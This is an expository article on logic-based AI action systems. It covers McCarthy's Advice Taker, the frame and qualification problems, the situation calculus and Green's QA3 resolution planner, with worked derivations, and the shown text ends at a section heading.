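# Deducing actions from stated premises: logic-based action systems, the frame problem and the qualification problem

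## Premises, deduction and action

A logic-based action system is a computer program that chooses its actions by deduction. People give it sentences that describe its surroundings, the effects of its actions, and at least one goal. The program derives further sentences by fixed rules, and when it derives an instruction to act, it carries the instruction out. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed such a program in 1958, called the Advice Taker. Much of the later research dealt with the sentences more than with the deduction, because it is surprisingly hard to write down what everyone knows about even a simple action, such as carrying a parcel through a door.

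A premise is a sentence that someone gives the system to reason from. A derivation is a sequence of steps from premises to a conclusion, where a rule of inference justifies each step.

### A small formal language

English is poorly suited to mechanical rules because its sentences can be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two meanings depending on how the listener groups its parts. A formal language uses parentheses so that each sentence can be read in only one way. First-order logic is the usual choice of formal language.

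Its simplest parts are names and predicates. A constant names one particular thing; here, r names a delivery robot. A predicate stands for a property or a relation, so HasPower(r) means "r has power". A variable, such as x, can stand for anything, and adding a quantifier makes a general claim: ∀x means "for every x" and ∃x means "there is an x such that". Connectives join or modify sentences: ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then" (implication). Logic books for mathematicians usually add function symbols, which build complex names from simpler ones, as in "the father of x".

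Two premises are enough to show the machinery at work:

1. ∀x (HasPower(x) → CanMove(x)). Every robot that has power can move.
2. HasPower(r). Robot r has power.

Substitution comes first. What holds for every x holds for r, so the program may drop the quantifier and put r in place of x:

3. HasPower(r) → CanMove(r). If r has power, r can move.

The other rule is modus ponens, which takes "if A then B" together with A and yields B. Lines 2 and 3 have exactly that shape, and the result is

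4. CanMove(r). Robot r can move.

Neither rule depends on what power or movement is, so a machine can apply both by comparing the forms of sentences. This is why deduction suits a computer. The encyclopedia's system has fifteen rules. Most come in pairs, where one rule introduces a symbol and the other eliminates it, as modus ponens eliminates the arrow.

### Entailment and truth

So far, the deduction only manipulates symbols. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises depends on what the symbols could mean. An interpretation fixes a domain, the collection of things the variables range over. It assigns each constant a thing in the domain and each one-place predicate the set of things it is true of. Premises entail a conclusion if every interpretation that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true.

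The word "every" does the work here. Let the domain be the whole numbers, read HasPower as "is divisible by four" and CanMove as "is even", and let r be 12. Both premises are true, and so is the conclusion. No other reading will do any better at separating them. Now try the inference backwards, from "every robot that has power can move" and "r can move" to "r has power". Keep the numbers but let r be 6. Every number divisible by four is even, 6 is even, and 6 is not divisible by four. A single interpretation of this sort shows that the premises do not entail the conclusion. (In the robot's own terms, r might be rolling down a ramp.)

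A set of rules is sound if it yields only conclusions that the premises entail, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves soundness by checking the rules one at a time. Since no single rule leads from true premises to a false conclusion, no finite chain of them does either. First-order logic is also complete, which means that every conclusion the premises entail can be derived from them.

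Soundness is a property of the rules and does not guarantee that the premises are true. Premise 1 is false of real robots, because a robot with full power and a broken wheel does not move. If r has a broken wheel, the conclusion of the derivation above is false even though every step is correct. Verifying the deductive part of such a program therefore establishes nothing about robots. McCarthy had planned to design the Advice Taker with Marvin Minsky, but in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) Minsky expected the logical approach to fail because of the difficulty of finding true premises. He held that stating the facts as assumptions that are always correct was "very much harder than is generally believed". He was not impressed by completeness either, since any exhaustive search achieves it.

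### Adding a premise

Suppose that somebody notices the wheel and tells the program:

5. BrokenWheel(r). Robot r has a broken wheel.

The program can still derive that r can move. Lines 1 to 4 are still a derivation with the new premise, since no step depends on the absence of other information. This property is monotonicity, which means that if a set of premises entails a conclusion, every larger set containing those premises entails it too. A conclusion that can be derived also remains derivable when premises are added, but the derivation may need a small change. Two of the encyclopedia's rules reason about an arbitrary thing under a temporary name, which must not appear in the premises they use. If a new premise contains that name, replacing the temporary name with a new one fixes the derivation.

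Telling the program more does not help. If we add the premise that no robot with a broken wheel can move, the program can derive "r cannot move", but it can still derive "r can move". In classical logic, any conclusion follows from such a contradiction. To prove an arbitrary sentence, such as "the lamp is on", the program assumes that the sentence is false. The premises still yield both "r can move" and its negation, and the rules allow the program to reject an assumption under which it can derive a contradiction. It therefore rejects the assumption and concludes that the lamp is on. The same steps prove that the lamp is off. Some logicians object to this and work with paraconsistent logics, which block it. If its premises are contradictory, a program that uses classical logic and acts on what it derives can derive every instruction that its language can express.

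In classical logic, the remedy is to rewrite premise 1 so that it covers only robots that have power and no broken wheel. But the program then cannot deduce that a working robot will move until someone adds the premise that its wheels are intact.

People do not usually reason this way. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) repeats, someone hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Logics that allow such withdrawals are called nonmonotonic. One of Minsky's central objections to logic as a basis for thinking was that each new axiom adds theorems and removes none, so there is no direct way to tell the system not to draw a certain kind of conclusion. He suggested that logicians had not felt the need for one because they do not build systems that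 somebody will later enlarge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) contrasts a mathematical proof, which has to cover every contingency, with a plan for a trip to the airport, where the traveller sensibly ignores earthquakes and meteor strikes and accepts that the plan may fail.

Monotonicity also has an advantage. Once someone has checked a derivation, they do not need to check it again when premises are added. A system that can withdraw conclusions does not provide this guarantee.

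### A robot, a door and a parcel

The robot now gets a job. It has four actions available, and four facts about its surroundings matter:

| Action | What it brings about | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | The door is open | Nothing stated |
| Close the door | The door is not open | Nothing stated |
| Carry the parcel to room B | The parcel is in room B | The door is open |
| Switch the lamp on | The lamp is on | Nothing stated |

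The four facts are whether the door is open, whether the parcel is in room B, whether the lamp is on and whether the wall is white. Each is a fluent, a property whose value can differ from one situation to another. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant, though people only ever state a few facts about it. At the start the door is closed, the parcel is in room A, the lamp is off and the wall is white. The open door is a precondition of carrying, something that must hold for an action to be possible or to have its usual effect. No action in the table depends on the colour of the wall or changes it.

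A door may be closed now and open later. If a program held both "the door is open" and "the door is not open" as premises, with no indication of when each was true, it would hold a contradiction. Premises about fluents, whose truth can change over time, must therefore specify the situation they describe.

### Instructions and facts

The ordinary way to get the parcel delivered is to write a two-line program: open the door, carry the parcel to room B. Both lines are imperatives, and the computer executes them in the order given. The program does not include the programmer's reasons, and if somebody swaps the lines, the robot arrives at a closed door.

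The alternative is to give the program a goal and declarative sentences, which describe how things are. Here the sentences give the starting situation and the contents of the table, and the goal is that the parcel be in room B. Working backwards from the goal, the program deduces that carrying the parcel would put it there, that carrying requires an open door, and that the door is closed but can be opened. It produces the same two instructions in the same order, without a programmer having to write them. To get a different plan, the programmer has to change only the description of the start or the goal. If the door is open at the start, the plan has only one step, and adding a lit lamp to the goal adds a step.

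In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), McCarthy observed that people instruct machines mainly in imperatives, but instruct one another mainly in declaratives that describe the situation, plus a few imperatives that state what is wanted. He saw advantages in both. Imperatives give the machine a ready-made procedure, which it carries out faster and which requires no earlier knowledge. Declaratives can use knowledge the machine already has, and they have logical consequences that the instructor doesn't need to spell out. Their meaning also depends much less on their order, so the instructor can add afterthoughts, and the instructor needs to know less about the program's current state.

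The history of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, lends him some support. The early system MYCIN reasoned about bacterial infections using a large body of procedural rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* recounts that it had no separate statement of background knowledge, not even a classification of the organisms involved. Designers of later systems moved such knowledge into a separate component. They then had to state a general fact only once, even if it had many uses, which made the systems easier to modify. The separation also proved essential for getting systems to explain their conclusions.

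In practice the separation is rarely complete. Robert Kowalski, in *Logic Programming*, describes declarative programming as an ideal in which the programmer states the problem and the relevant knowledge, and the computer determines how to use them. Prolog, a programming language built on logic, tries the ways of reaching a goal one at a time, in the order the programmer wrote them, and backs up when one fails. The order of the sentences therefore affects the search, even where it doesn't affect what they entail. Minsky went further and rejected the complete separation of specific knowledge from general rules of inference as "much too radical". He thought a fact needs to come with information about when to use it and when not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most researchers would now see his problems, such as reasoning efficiently and building large bodies of knowledge,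 as challenges to any approach, including the one he preferred. That seems right about efficiency and scale, but it is a weaker answer to his complaint about monotonicity, which is a property of classical logic in particular.

The robot's premises leave a good deal out, although they look complete. Suppose that the robot opens the door and carries the parcel through. Anyone would assume that the wall is still white, but the premises do not entail it. They describe only what each action changes, so they are all true even in an interpretation where the wall turns green along the way. The frame problem is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

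The objection to premise 1 also applies to the premise about carrying. An open door is not enough if the parcel is too heavy, the floor is wet or the gripper has lost its hold, and no one can list every such condition. The qualification problem is how to reason about actions when their conditions cannot all be listed.

A person watching the robot can read its premises and, because every derivation is finite, trace any conclusion back to a finite number of them. This may help her predict what the robot will do next and correct it by changing a premise. How much she can learn from the premises is uncertain, because they may be false or incomplete, and the robot's behaviour may depend on more than they contain.

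## The Advice Taker and its first critic

In November 1958 McCarthy described the Advice Taker to a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. The proceedings, published in 1959, include the argument that followed his talk. *Programs with Common Sense* contains a design and a worked example about getting to an airport, but no experiment or running program. McCarthy admits that some of the hardest parts would have to wait for another paper.

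### What McCarthy proposed

McCarthy ultimately wanted programs that learn from experience as well as people do. R. M. Friedberg had tried having a machine make random changes to a program and test the result. McCarthy (1986) recalled in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that this method learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. He thought the defect was that what people would call a small change in behaviour is usually not a small change in a program's text. It is more often a small change in beliefs about the world. He therefore decided to build a program that people could tell things, and to leave learning until later. He thought a program couldn't learn something unless it could also be told it.

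The Advice Taker got its name because McCarthy hoped to improve the program's behaviour by giving it new facts as advice, without rewriting it, as he explained in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963). The advantages he claimed for declarative sentences all serve that purpose. He later added that the same fact can be used for different purposes. In his example, someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one, whereas a procedure for making noise doesn't help explain it.

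McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and anything people tell it. He did not say how wide that class must be. His definition doesn't require the program to know much, or its premises to be true.

The Advice Taker would store its sentences as lists in the computer's memory. McCarthy expected it to have a single rule of inference, which would combine substitution with modus ponens to avoid filling the machine with special cases of general sentences. An "immediate deduction routine" would take a list of premises and, at first, write down everything that follows from them in one step. It would use no knowledge of the subject. McCarthy wrote that any intelligence the program had would be in the procedures that choose the routine's premises. These procedures should never give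 the routine all the stored sentences at once, because the deduction would take too long.

To find premises, the program needs a way to organize its information. McCarthy gave each object a property list, which records facts about the object that can't be worked out from its name. In his example, 1776 is an object to most Americans because they associate it with the American Revolution, but 3812 is not, because most people can say nothing about it except what they can work out from its digits.

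The program would run in a cycle. It would apply the deduction routine to a list of premises, pick out the conclusions that are imperatives, and obey them. An imperative might be to move something, print a sentence, or transfer sentences from one list to another. It might also be to start another round of deducing and obeying, so the program's conclusions could direct its reasoning.

### From the desk to the airport

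In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. His car is at home too. The solution is to walk to the car and drive. These are the premises, with "I" as the name of the man:

| No. | Premise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at(I, desk) | I am at my desk |
| 2 | at(desk, home) | The desk is at home |
| 3 | at(car, home) | The car is at home |
| 4 | at(home, county) | Home is in the county |
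| 5 | at(airport, county) | The airport is in the county |
| 6 | at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z) | If x is at y and y is at z, x is at z |
| 7 | transitive(at) | "At" is a transitive relation |
| 8 | transitive(u) → (u(x, y) ∧ u(y, z) → u(x, z)) | What it means for any relation u to be transitive |
| 9 | at(I, y) ∧ walkable(x) ∧ at(y, x) ∧ at(z, x) → can(go(y, z, walking)) | Within a walkable place, I can walk from where I am to any other spot |
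| 10 | at(I, car) ∧ at(car, y) ∧ drivable(x) ∧ at(y, x) ∧ at(z, x) → can(go(y, z, driving)) | Within a drivable place, I can drive from where the car is if I am at the car |
| 11 | walkable(home) | Home is walkable |
| 12 | drivable(county) | The county is drivable |
| 13 | did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | After going from x to y, I am at y |
| 14 | want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport |
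| 15 | (x → can(y)) ∧ (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z) | If x makes action y possible and y brings about z, then y leads from x to z |
| 16 | canachult(x, y, z) ∧ canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v) | Two such steps can form a plan: first y, then u |
| 17 | x ∧ canachult(x, prog(y, z), w) ∧ want(w) → do(y) | If x holds, and a plan leads from x to something I want, do the first step |

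Premises 7 and 8 are a more abstract way to obtain premise 6. Premises 1 to 14 concern this trip or travel in general, and McCarthy expected the last three to serve for almost any problem of this kind. The program derives eight propositions, lettered here to keep them apart from the premises:

- A. at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking)). This comes from the rule for walking, since home is walkable and contains both the desk and the car.
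- B. at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving)). This comes from the rule for driving, since the county is drivable and contains both home and the airport, and the car is at home.
- C. did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, car). Premise 13 gives the effect of the walk.
- D. did(go(home, airport, driving)) → at(I, airport). Premise 13 also gives the effect of the drive.
- E. canachult(at(I, desk), go(desk, car, walking), at(I, car)). Premise 15 combines A and C.
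- F. canachult(at(I, car), go(home, airport, driving), at(I, airport)). Premise 15 combines B and D.
- G. canachult(at(I, desk), prog(walk, drive), at(I, airport)). Here "walk" is short for go(desk, car, walking) and "drive" for go(home, airport, driving). Premise 16 joins the two into one plan.
- H. do(go(desk, car, walking)). Premise 17 applies because the man is at his desk, the plan leads from there to the airport, and he wants to be at the airport.

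Line H is an imperative, and deriving it starts the walk. Everything before it is declarative. Without premise 17, the program could work out how to reach the airport but would never derive the instruction to leave the desk.

McCarthy also sketched how the program would collect its premises. It would start with only the goal, want(at(I, airport)), on its main list. It would look for a property list under that exact heading and presumably find none. Next it would try want(at(I, x)), the general problem of getting somewhere, where it would find the rules for walking and driving, the effect of going, and an instruction to find out where it is. Under want(x), the most general heading, it would find premises 15 to 17. It would find the rest by searching upwards from the property lists of the starting point and the destination until it reached a place that contains both. McCarthy had not worked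 out the rules for these searches but hoped to do so in another paper before anyone began programming.

### Running the example further

Some of the notation goes beyond first-order logic. Predicates should apply to objects, but want and canachult apply to whole sentences such as at(I, airport). McCarthy later described a solution called reification, which treats a sentence as an object that other sentences can refer to. Premise 17 would still need care, because it uses x both as a sentence that has to be true and as an object inside canachult.

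A more serious problem appears when the man reaches his car. Suppose the program records did(go(desk, car, walking)). Premise 13 then gives at(I, car). But at(I, desk) is still a premise, and none of the other premises can remove it. Lines A to H are still a correct derivation, so the program would derive the same instruction and send him from the desk to the car again. The two locations do not even produce a contradiction, since no premise rules out being in two places at once.

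The next instruction should be to drive, but premise 17 covers only plans with two parts, and only the drive is left. McCarthy noted that he still needed a way to treat a single action as a one-step program. If that were added and the man drove to the airport, the premises would place him at the airport, at the car and at his desk. The car would still be at home, because premise 13 changes only the driver's location, so by transitivity the man would be at home too. McCarthy's 1963 memo instead ties each such fact to a situation, so at(I, home)(s) means that I am at home in situation s.

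Because did has no time attached to it either, true advice can lead to a wrong plan. Before the man stands up, someone could truthfully tell the program that he has not walked to the car. In classical logic an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the program could derive did(go(desk, car, walking)) → at(I, airport). Premise 15 combines this with line A to give the conclusion that walking to the car can take him to the airport. The full rules of first-order logic allow this conclusion, though McCarthy's single rule of inference may be too weak to reach it.

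Premise 17 also gives the program no way to choose between plans. Suppose we add premises that the man can telephone for a taxi from his desk and, once it arrives, ride it to the airport. The program now derives instructions to walk to the car and to telephone, and it obeys both. Adding a premise that the taxi is cheaper would not help, because in a monotonic logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

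The original premises already yield some useless plans. By premise 9, the man can walk from his desk to his desk, since both ends of the walk are at home. Afterwards he is at his desk, and line G gives a plan from there to the airport. Premise 16 joins the walk to that plan, and premise 17 yields do(go(desk, desk, walking)). The program could add any number of such walks to the plan. Whether it would derive them depends on the procedures controlling its search, which McCarthy had not written.

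### Bar-Hillel's objections

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on machine translation, criticised the paper as soon as the discussion opened. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said it belonged in "the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed. He said that he had no time to discuss its philosophical assumptions and would concentrate on the airport example.

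Bar-Hillel first objected to the word "at". Because McCarthy puts the man at his desk and the desk at home, Bar-Hillel took the word to mean something like being part of a thing or right next to it. Being next to something is not transitive, since a chain of neighbours would otherwise put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he was not trying to capture the English word, and that "at" was only a convenient name for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it. That relation is transitive and suits the desk, the home and the county, but it is less suitable for a man, who is not a place, or for a car, which is a place that moves. However, the objection does not affect the derivation, because none of the eight steps uses transitivity. Each place they mention is directly at the place that the rule requires.

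Bar-Hillel's objection about time is stronger. He pointed out that the right decision depends on when the man is at his desk, when he has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast his car goes. McCarthy agreed that a practical program would need a more complicated model. But adding clock times and distances would not be enough to repair the example, because the program would still have no way to represent that the man has left his desk.

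Bar-Hillel also thought it incredible that a machine could reach "Walk from your desk to your car!" by sound deduction. It might be cheaper to call a taxi, he said, or the man might decide to cancel his flight. The conclusion does follow from the premises, because premise 17 licenses the first step of any plan that leads to something the man wants. But if line H is read as an imperative, it is neither true nor false, so the definition of entailment, which depends on truth, does not directly cover it. If do(y) instead means that y is what the man should do, line H follows in the ordinary sense, but premise 17 is false whenever there is a better plan. Bar-Hillel's taxi is then a counterexample to premise 17 and does not show that the deduction is unsound.

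McCarthy's reply also separates the logic from its premises: "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed." He added that the intended conclusion was the instruction to walk to the car, not that the man is at the airport. This fairly describes line H, but line G makes a stronger claim, that the plan is possible and ends at the airport, with no exception for a flat tyre.

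Bar-Hillel mainly criticized how the program would find its premises. McCarthy had claimed that a machine as good as a human at finding its way around would already have almost all of them in memory. Bar-Hillel saw only an unimportant point in this, that a machine needs human knowledge to behave like a human. He asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" would pick out the few it needed. People often fail at this, and he did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. He thought choosing the relevant facts was far harder than finding good methods of deduction, which other researchers were already studying.

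McCarthy answered the question about memory by saying he had wanted to explain why he had not simply included a premise such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". People do not remember a separate sentence for every pair of places they know (a thousand places make almost half a million pairs), so it would be cheating to give the machine such sentences at the start. This is a good reason for making the program derive the route, but it doesn't explain how the program would select its premises. On that question, his reply adds nothing to the paper's sketch of property lists.

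Bar-Hillel asked for more than the Advice Taker needs, because the program only has to find enough premises to derive a good action and can leave most other facts unclassified. But a small set of premises can support a plan while omitting a fact that makes the plan bad. If the program never retrieves the fact that the car is at the garage, it will send the man to an empty driveway. Bar-Hillel's question therefore remained open, and researchers argued about relevance for decades.

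Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition, made the opposite objection. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and that people have to invent deductive logic like anything else. He thought the test of McCarthy's program should be whether McCarthy could change it until it worked. When Bar-Hillel pressed him, he said he was defending McCarthy, not the program.

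McCarthy and Bar-Hillel agreed that the model was too simple for practical use, but disagreed about what would happen when someone enlarged it. Bar-Hillel expected that making the argument deductively sound would increase its complexity by many orders of magnitude. McCarthy maintained that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that complexity would be easy to add once they were solved. He was right that a small example is enough to show the difficulties, since the example of the man who never leaves his desk needs only a few premises. His optimism about adding complexity is harder to defend, because he himself wrote in 1986 that whenever researchers tentatively settled on some axioms, they could think of situations in which the axioms did not apply.

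### What the group built

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and his colleagues began by developing the programming language LISP "in order to program the Advice Taker", as McCarthy put it in *LISP*. LISP manipulates lists of symbols, which suited a program that would store its sentences as lists. In *History of Lisp*, McCarthy (1979) also counted property lists among the theoretical ideas of the Advice Taker, and LISP had them from its first implementation.

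The Advice Taker made less progress. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an April 1959 progress report, McCarthy, Minsky and Rochester (1959) listed it among the projects still under way but called it "a proposed system". They also warned that LISP, even combined with other programming languages, would not provide all the flexibility they hoped to get from the Advice Taker. McCarthy used the word "proposed" again a year later in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, his first journal article on LISP.

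In a later progress report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Minsky wrote that Minsky and S. R. Russell, the programmer who had coded LISP's first interpreter, had started programming a version of the Advice Taker. They began with routines for achieving goals by setting up subgoals. McCarthy's later accounts do not mention a finished program. In July 1963 he still described the Advice Taker as a program that "is to decide what to do by reasoning", and said that its first requirement was a formal system for stating facts about situations, goals and actions. When he listed the main early uses of LISP that he could remember, he named programs for electrical networks, symbolic integration and proof-checking.

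McCarthy recalled that people received the idea well but that very few tried to program it in the years that followed. The main attempt was Fischer Black's 1964 Harvard doctoral dissertation on answering questions by deduction. McCarthy himself worked mostly on preliminary projects, mainly LISP. His chief reason for not attempting an implementation was that he first wanted to learn how to express common sense knowledge in logic, and in 1986 he wrote that this was still his goal.

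By then McCarthy had returned to the traveller. In a working note, *The travel problem in FOL and Prolog* (1983), he considered how to formalise a trip to a conference in Karlsruhe. This traveller would have to gather information and overcome obstacles on the way, and would postpone every decision that could wait. Instead of a rule that starts every plan, McCarthy wanted a proof that booking the flight was the only action the traveller had to take immediately. The first requirement on his list was that facts must either change their truth values or carry a time or a situation, because situations change.

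## Situations and planning as proof

Long before his note about Karlsruhe, McCarthy chose to attach a situation to every fact that can change. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) developed McCarthy's 1963 memo into a formalism they called the situation calculus. They wrote the paper partly to answer Bar-Hillel, who had remarked in 1958 that the Advice Taker rested on philosophical assumptions.

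### Facts about situations

A program can use the few facts it holds about a situation to deduce others, including facts about situations that could follow from it. Some of those situations never occur. In an example from McCarthy and Hayes, Mr Smith has been offered $250 for his car and will not accept. The situation in which he sells is partly undefined, since nothing determines his state of mind in it, but he knows enough about it to turn the offer down. A planner needs such situations because it has to consider actions that it will not take. It could not rely on clock times alone, because two courses of action can lead to different situations at the same time.

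In this notation a fluent takes a situation as one of its arguments, so at(p, x, s) means that person p is at place x in situation s. The most important function is result(p, a, s), whose value is the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. With only one agent, result(a, s) is enough. Since the value of result is a situation, one result can go inside another to describe a sequence of actions.

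An effect axiom is a premise that gives what an action changes. McCarthy and Hayes's example, with some of the names changed, is about opening a safe, x, with a key, k:

at(p, x, s) ∧ has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) → open(x, result(p, unlock(x, k), s))

If p is at the safe in situation s and has the key in s, and the key fits the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with the key. Written as an implication, this rule has the preconditions on the left of the arrow and the effect on the right. Whether p has the key and whether p is at the safe can change, so both predicates take s as an argument. Whether the key fits does not depend on the situation, so "fits" does not take s.

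This solves the problem of the man who never leaves his desk. "I am at my desk" now holds in the first situation, and "I am at my car" holds in the situation that results from the walk. Both can remain premises forever, because the first no longer determines where he is after the walk.

McCarthy and Hayes regarded it as a blemish that the result function is defined only within a representation of the world and not in the world itself. They imagine asking someone how he would feel tonight if he challenged an acquaintance to a duel tomorrow and the acquaintance accepted. He might reply that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it, and that his feelings would depend on whether the words had inexplicably popped out or somebody had drugged him. When a person is not actually going to take an action, naming the action does not settle which situation would follow.

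### Representation and search

McCarthy and Hayes divided the problem of intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that the solutions of problems follow from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses those facts to find a solution and decide what to do. They thought most earlier research in artificial intelligence had dealt with the heuristic part, and devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

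To separate the two, they described an imaginary "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me". A person gives the program a proof, and it only checks the steps. If the proof shows that the program should perform an action, the program performs it. Such a program needs adequate premises but does not have to search for the proof. By this division, most of Bar-Hillel's complaint about picking a few useful facts out of millions concerns the heuristic part, which the paper does not address.

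Cordell Green, a doctoral student at Stanford who worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a question-answering program called QA3. He described it in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems* (Green 1969) and credited McCarthy with the Advice Taker approach behind it. The user typed premises and questions in first-order logic at a teletype, and QA3 treated each question as a theorem to prove.

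Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* gives the simplest example. The user enters the premises that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, then asks whether some y is an animal. QA3 outputs "yes, y = Smith". If it cannot prove a statement, it tries to prove the negation. It returns "no proof found" if it reaches its time or space limit, and "insufficient information" if both searches end without reaching a limit.

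A request for a plan has the same form as the question about Smith. The user asks whether there is a situation in which the goal holds, and the name of that situation contains the plan.

### From b to c to d

Green's first planning example is about an object that a robot can push. Green gave each action its own function from situations to situations, but the notation here uses result throughout. There are three premises:

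- at(b, s₁). The object is at b in situation s₁.
- ∀s (at(b, s) → at(c, result(push(b, c), s))). Pushing the object from b to c brings it to c.
- ∀s (at(c, s) → at(d, result(push(c, d), s))). Pushing it from c to d brings it to d.

The question is ∃s at(d, s): is there a situation in which the object is at d?

QA3 derives the answer with a single rule, resolution, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of literals joined by "or". A literal is a simple statement or its negation. The implication "if A then B" is equivalent to the clause ¬A ∨ B. If one clause contains a literal and another contains its negation, the rule removes both and joins the remaining literals into a new clause. From A and ¬A ∨ B it yields B, so modus ponens is a special case. When the literals contain variables, the program first uses unification to find substitutions that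 make them match.

The proof is by contradiction. QA3 assumes that the answer to the question is no, meaning that the object is at d in no situation, and tries to derive a contradiction from this assumption and the premises. A contradiction alone would show only that a suitable situation exists. To find out which one, Green added an extra literal, answer(s), to the negated question. The proof has seven lines:

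| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬at(d, s) ∨ answer(s) | Negated question |
| 2 | ¬at(c, s) ∨ at(d, result(push(c, d), s)) | Premise about pushing from c to d |
| 3 | ¬at(c, s) ∨ answer(result(push(c, d), s)) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬at(b, s) ∨ at(c, result(push(b, c), s)) | Premise about pushing from b to c |
| 5 | ¬at(b, s) ∨ answer(result(push(c, d), result(push(b, c), s))) | Lines 3 and 4 |
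| 6 | at(b, s₁) | Starting position |
| 7 | answer(result(push(c, d), result(push(b, c), s₁))) | Lines 5 and 6 |

Line 1 means that either the object is not at d in situation s, or s is an answer. To resolve it with line 2, the program has to match "at d in s" with "at d after the push from c". The s in line 1 is independent of the s in line 2, so the program can replace it with result(push(c, d), s). The two literals about d then cancel. The same replacement puts the last action of the plan into the answer literal. Line 3 means that if the object is at c in s, pushing it from c to d is an answer.

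The next step uses the premise about pushing from b to c in the same way. The literals about c cancel, and the answer literal gains the earlier push. Line 5 leaves only one thing to prove, that the object is at b in some situation. Line 6 supplies that situation, s₁, so the literals about b cancel and only the answer literal remains in line 7. Without it, line 7 would be an empty clause, which is a contradiction.

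The innermost action in the plan comes first, so the object is pushed from b to c and then from c to d. Here the program found the last action first because it worked backwards from the goal. Another search strategy could combine the clauses in a different order, but Green proved that any answer this method produces follows from the premises, whatever the strategy.

QA3 needs no premise like the Advice Taker's rule for joining two steps into a plan, because nesting one result inside another already does this. It concludes that the goal would hold in a certain situation and never derives an instruction, so a person or another program has to decide to bring that situation about. This avoids the awkward question of how an imperative can follow from facts. However, it doesn't help to choose a good plan. QA3 only tries to prove that some suitable situation exists, so if the premises allowed both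 driving and taking a taxi to the airport, it could stop at whichever it proved first.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Suppose that a robot at a wants to reach d. Action i takes it to either b or c, but the premises do not settle which. From b, action j leads to d, and from c, action k does. Green's premises are:

- at(a, s₀)
- ∀s (at(a, s) → at(b, result(i, s)) ∨ at(c, result(i, s)))
- ∀s (at(b, s) → at(d, result(j, s)))
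- ∀s (at(c, s) → at(d, result(k, s)))

The proof uses the negated question twice. With the premise about j, it gives "if the robot is at b, doing j is an answer". With the premise about k, it gives "if the robot is at c, doing k is an answer". QA3 resolves the second of these clauses with the premise about i. The literals about c cancel, which leaves the possibility that i took the robot to b, together with the answer "i, then k". Resolving this with the clause about j cancels the literals about b and adds another answer, "i, then j". After the program uses the starting position, two answer literals remain:

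answer(result(j, result(i, s₀))) ∨ answer(result(k, result(i, s₀)))

This proves that the robot can reach d, but it isn't a plan the robot can follow, because it doesn't specify whether to do j or k.

To get a usable plan, Green added a test that gives the robot's location in a situation and a function that selects one of two alternatives according to the test. With premises that describe both, QA3 can derive "do i; if you are then at b, do j; otherwise do k". The earlier disjunctive proof is still available, so the user must also make the program reject any clause containing two answers that cannot be unified. Green also described a method that extracts the test from the disjunctive proof. The clause with two answers appeared in that proof when the literals about b cancelled, so being at b is the condition that decides between the two answers.

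The conditional plan works only if the robot can find out where it is after doing i. Green's premises define its location but do not mention sensing. McCarthy and Hayes met a similar difficulty with a combination safe. Dialling the correct combination opens the safe, so a program could prove that "dial the combination" will work even for somebody who does not know it. They therefore introduced a separate function for a person's idea of the combination. A person can always act on that idea, but the program needs a further premise that the idea is correct to prove that the safe will open.

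Green also formalised an action that obtains information. A robot can get from a to b but doesn't know the way to c, and a guide at b will provide a path if asked. The intended plan is to go to b, ask, and take the path. But Green's answer applies the path to the situation in which the robot reaches b, rather than the later one in which it has asked. His premises permit this because they treat the path as usable in every situation, even before the robot knows it. A machine that executed the answer literally would need the guide's information before asking for it.

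McCarthy and Hayes also covered plans with loops. Their example is to walk 17 blocks south, turn right, and keep walking until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". They wrote the plan as an ordinary computer program, with a variable, s, for the state of the world. The computer can change the other variables in its memory, but it can change s only by acting. Zohar Manna's method turns the claim that this plan gets John home from his office into one sentence of first-order logic. Proving the sentence requires facts about the streets and a principle of induction to show that the walk ends.

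They presented loops and the acquisition of knowledge as advances over Green's work. But their method verifies a plan that somebody has already written, which suits the Missouri program, whereas Green's QA3 also had to find the plan.

### What QA3 solved

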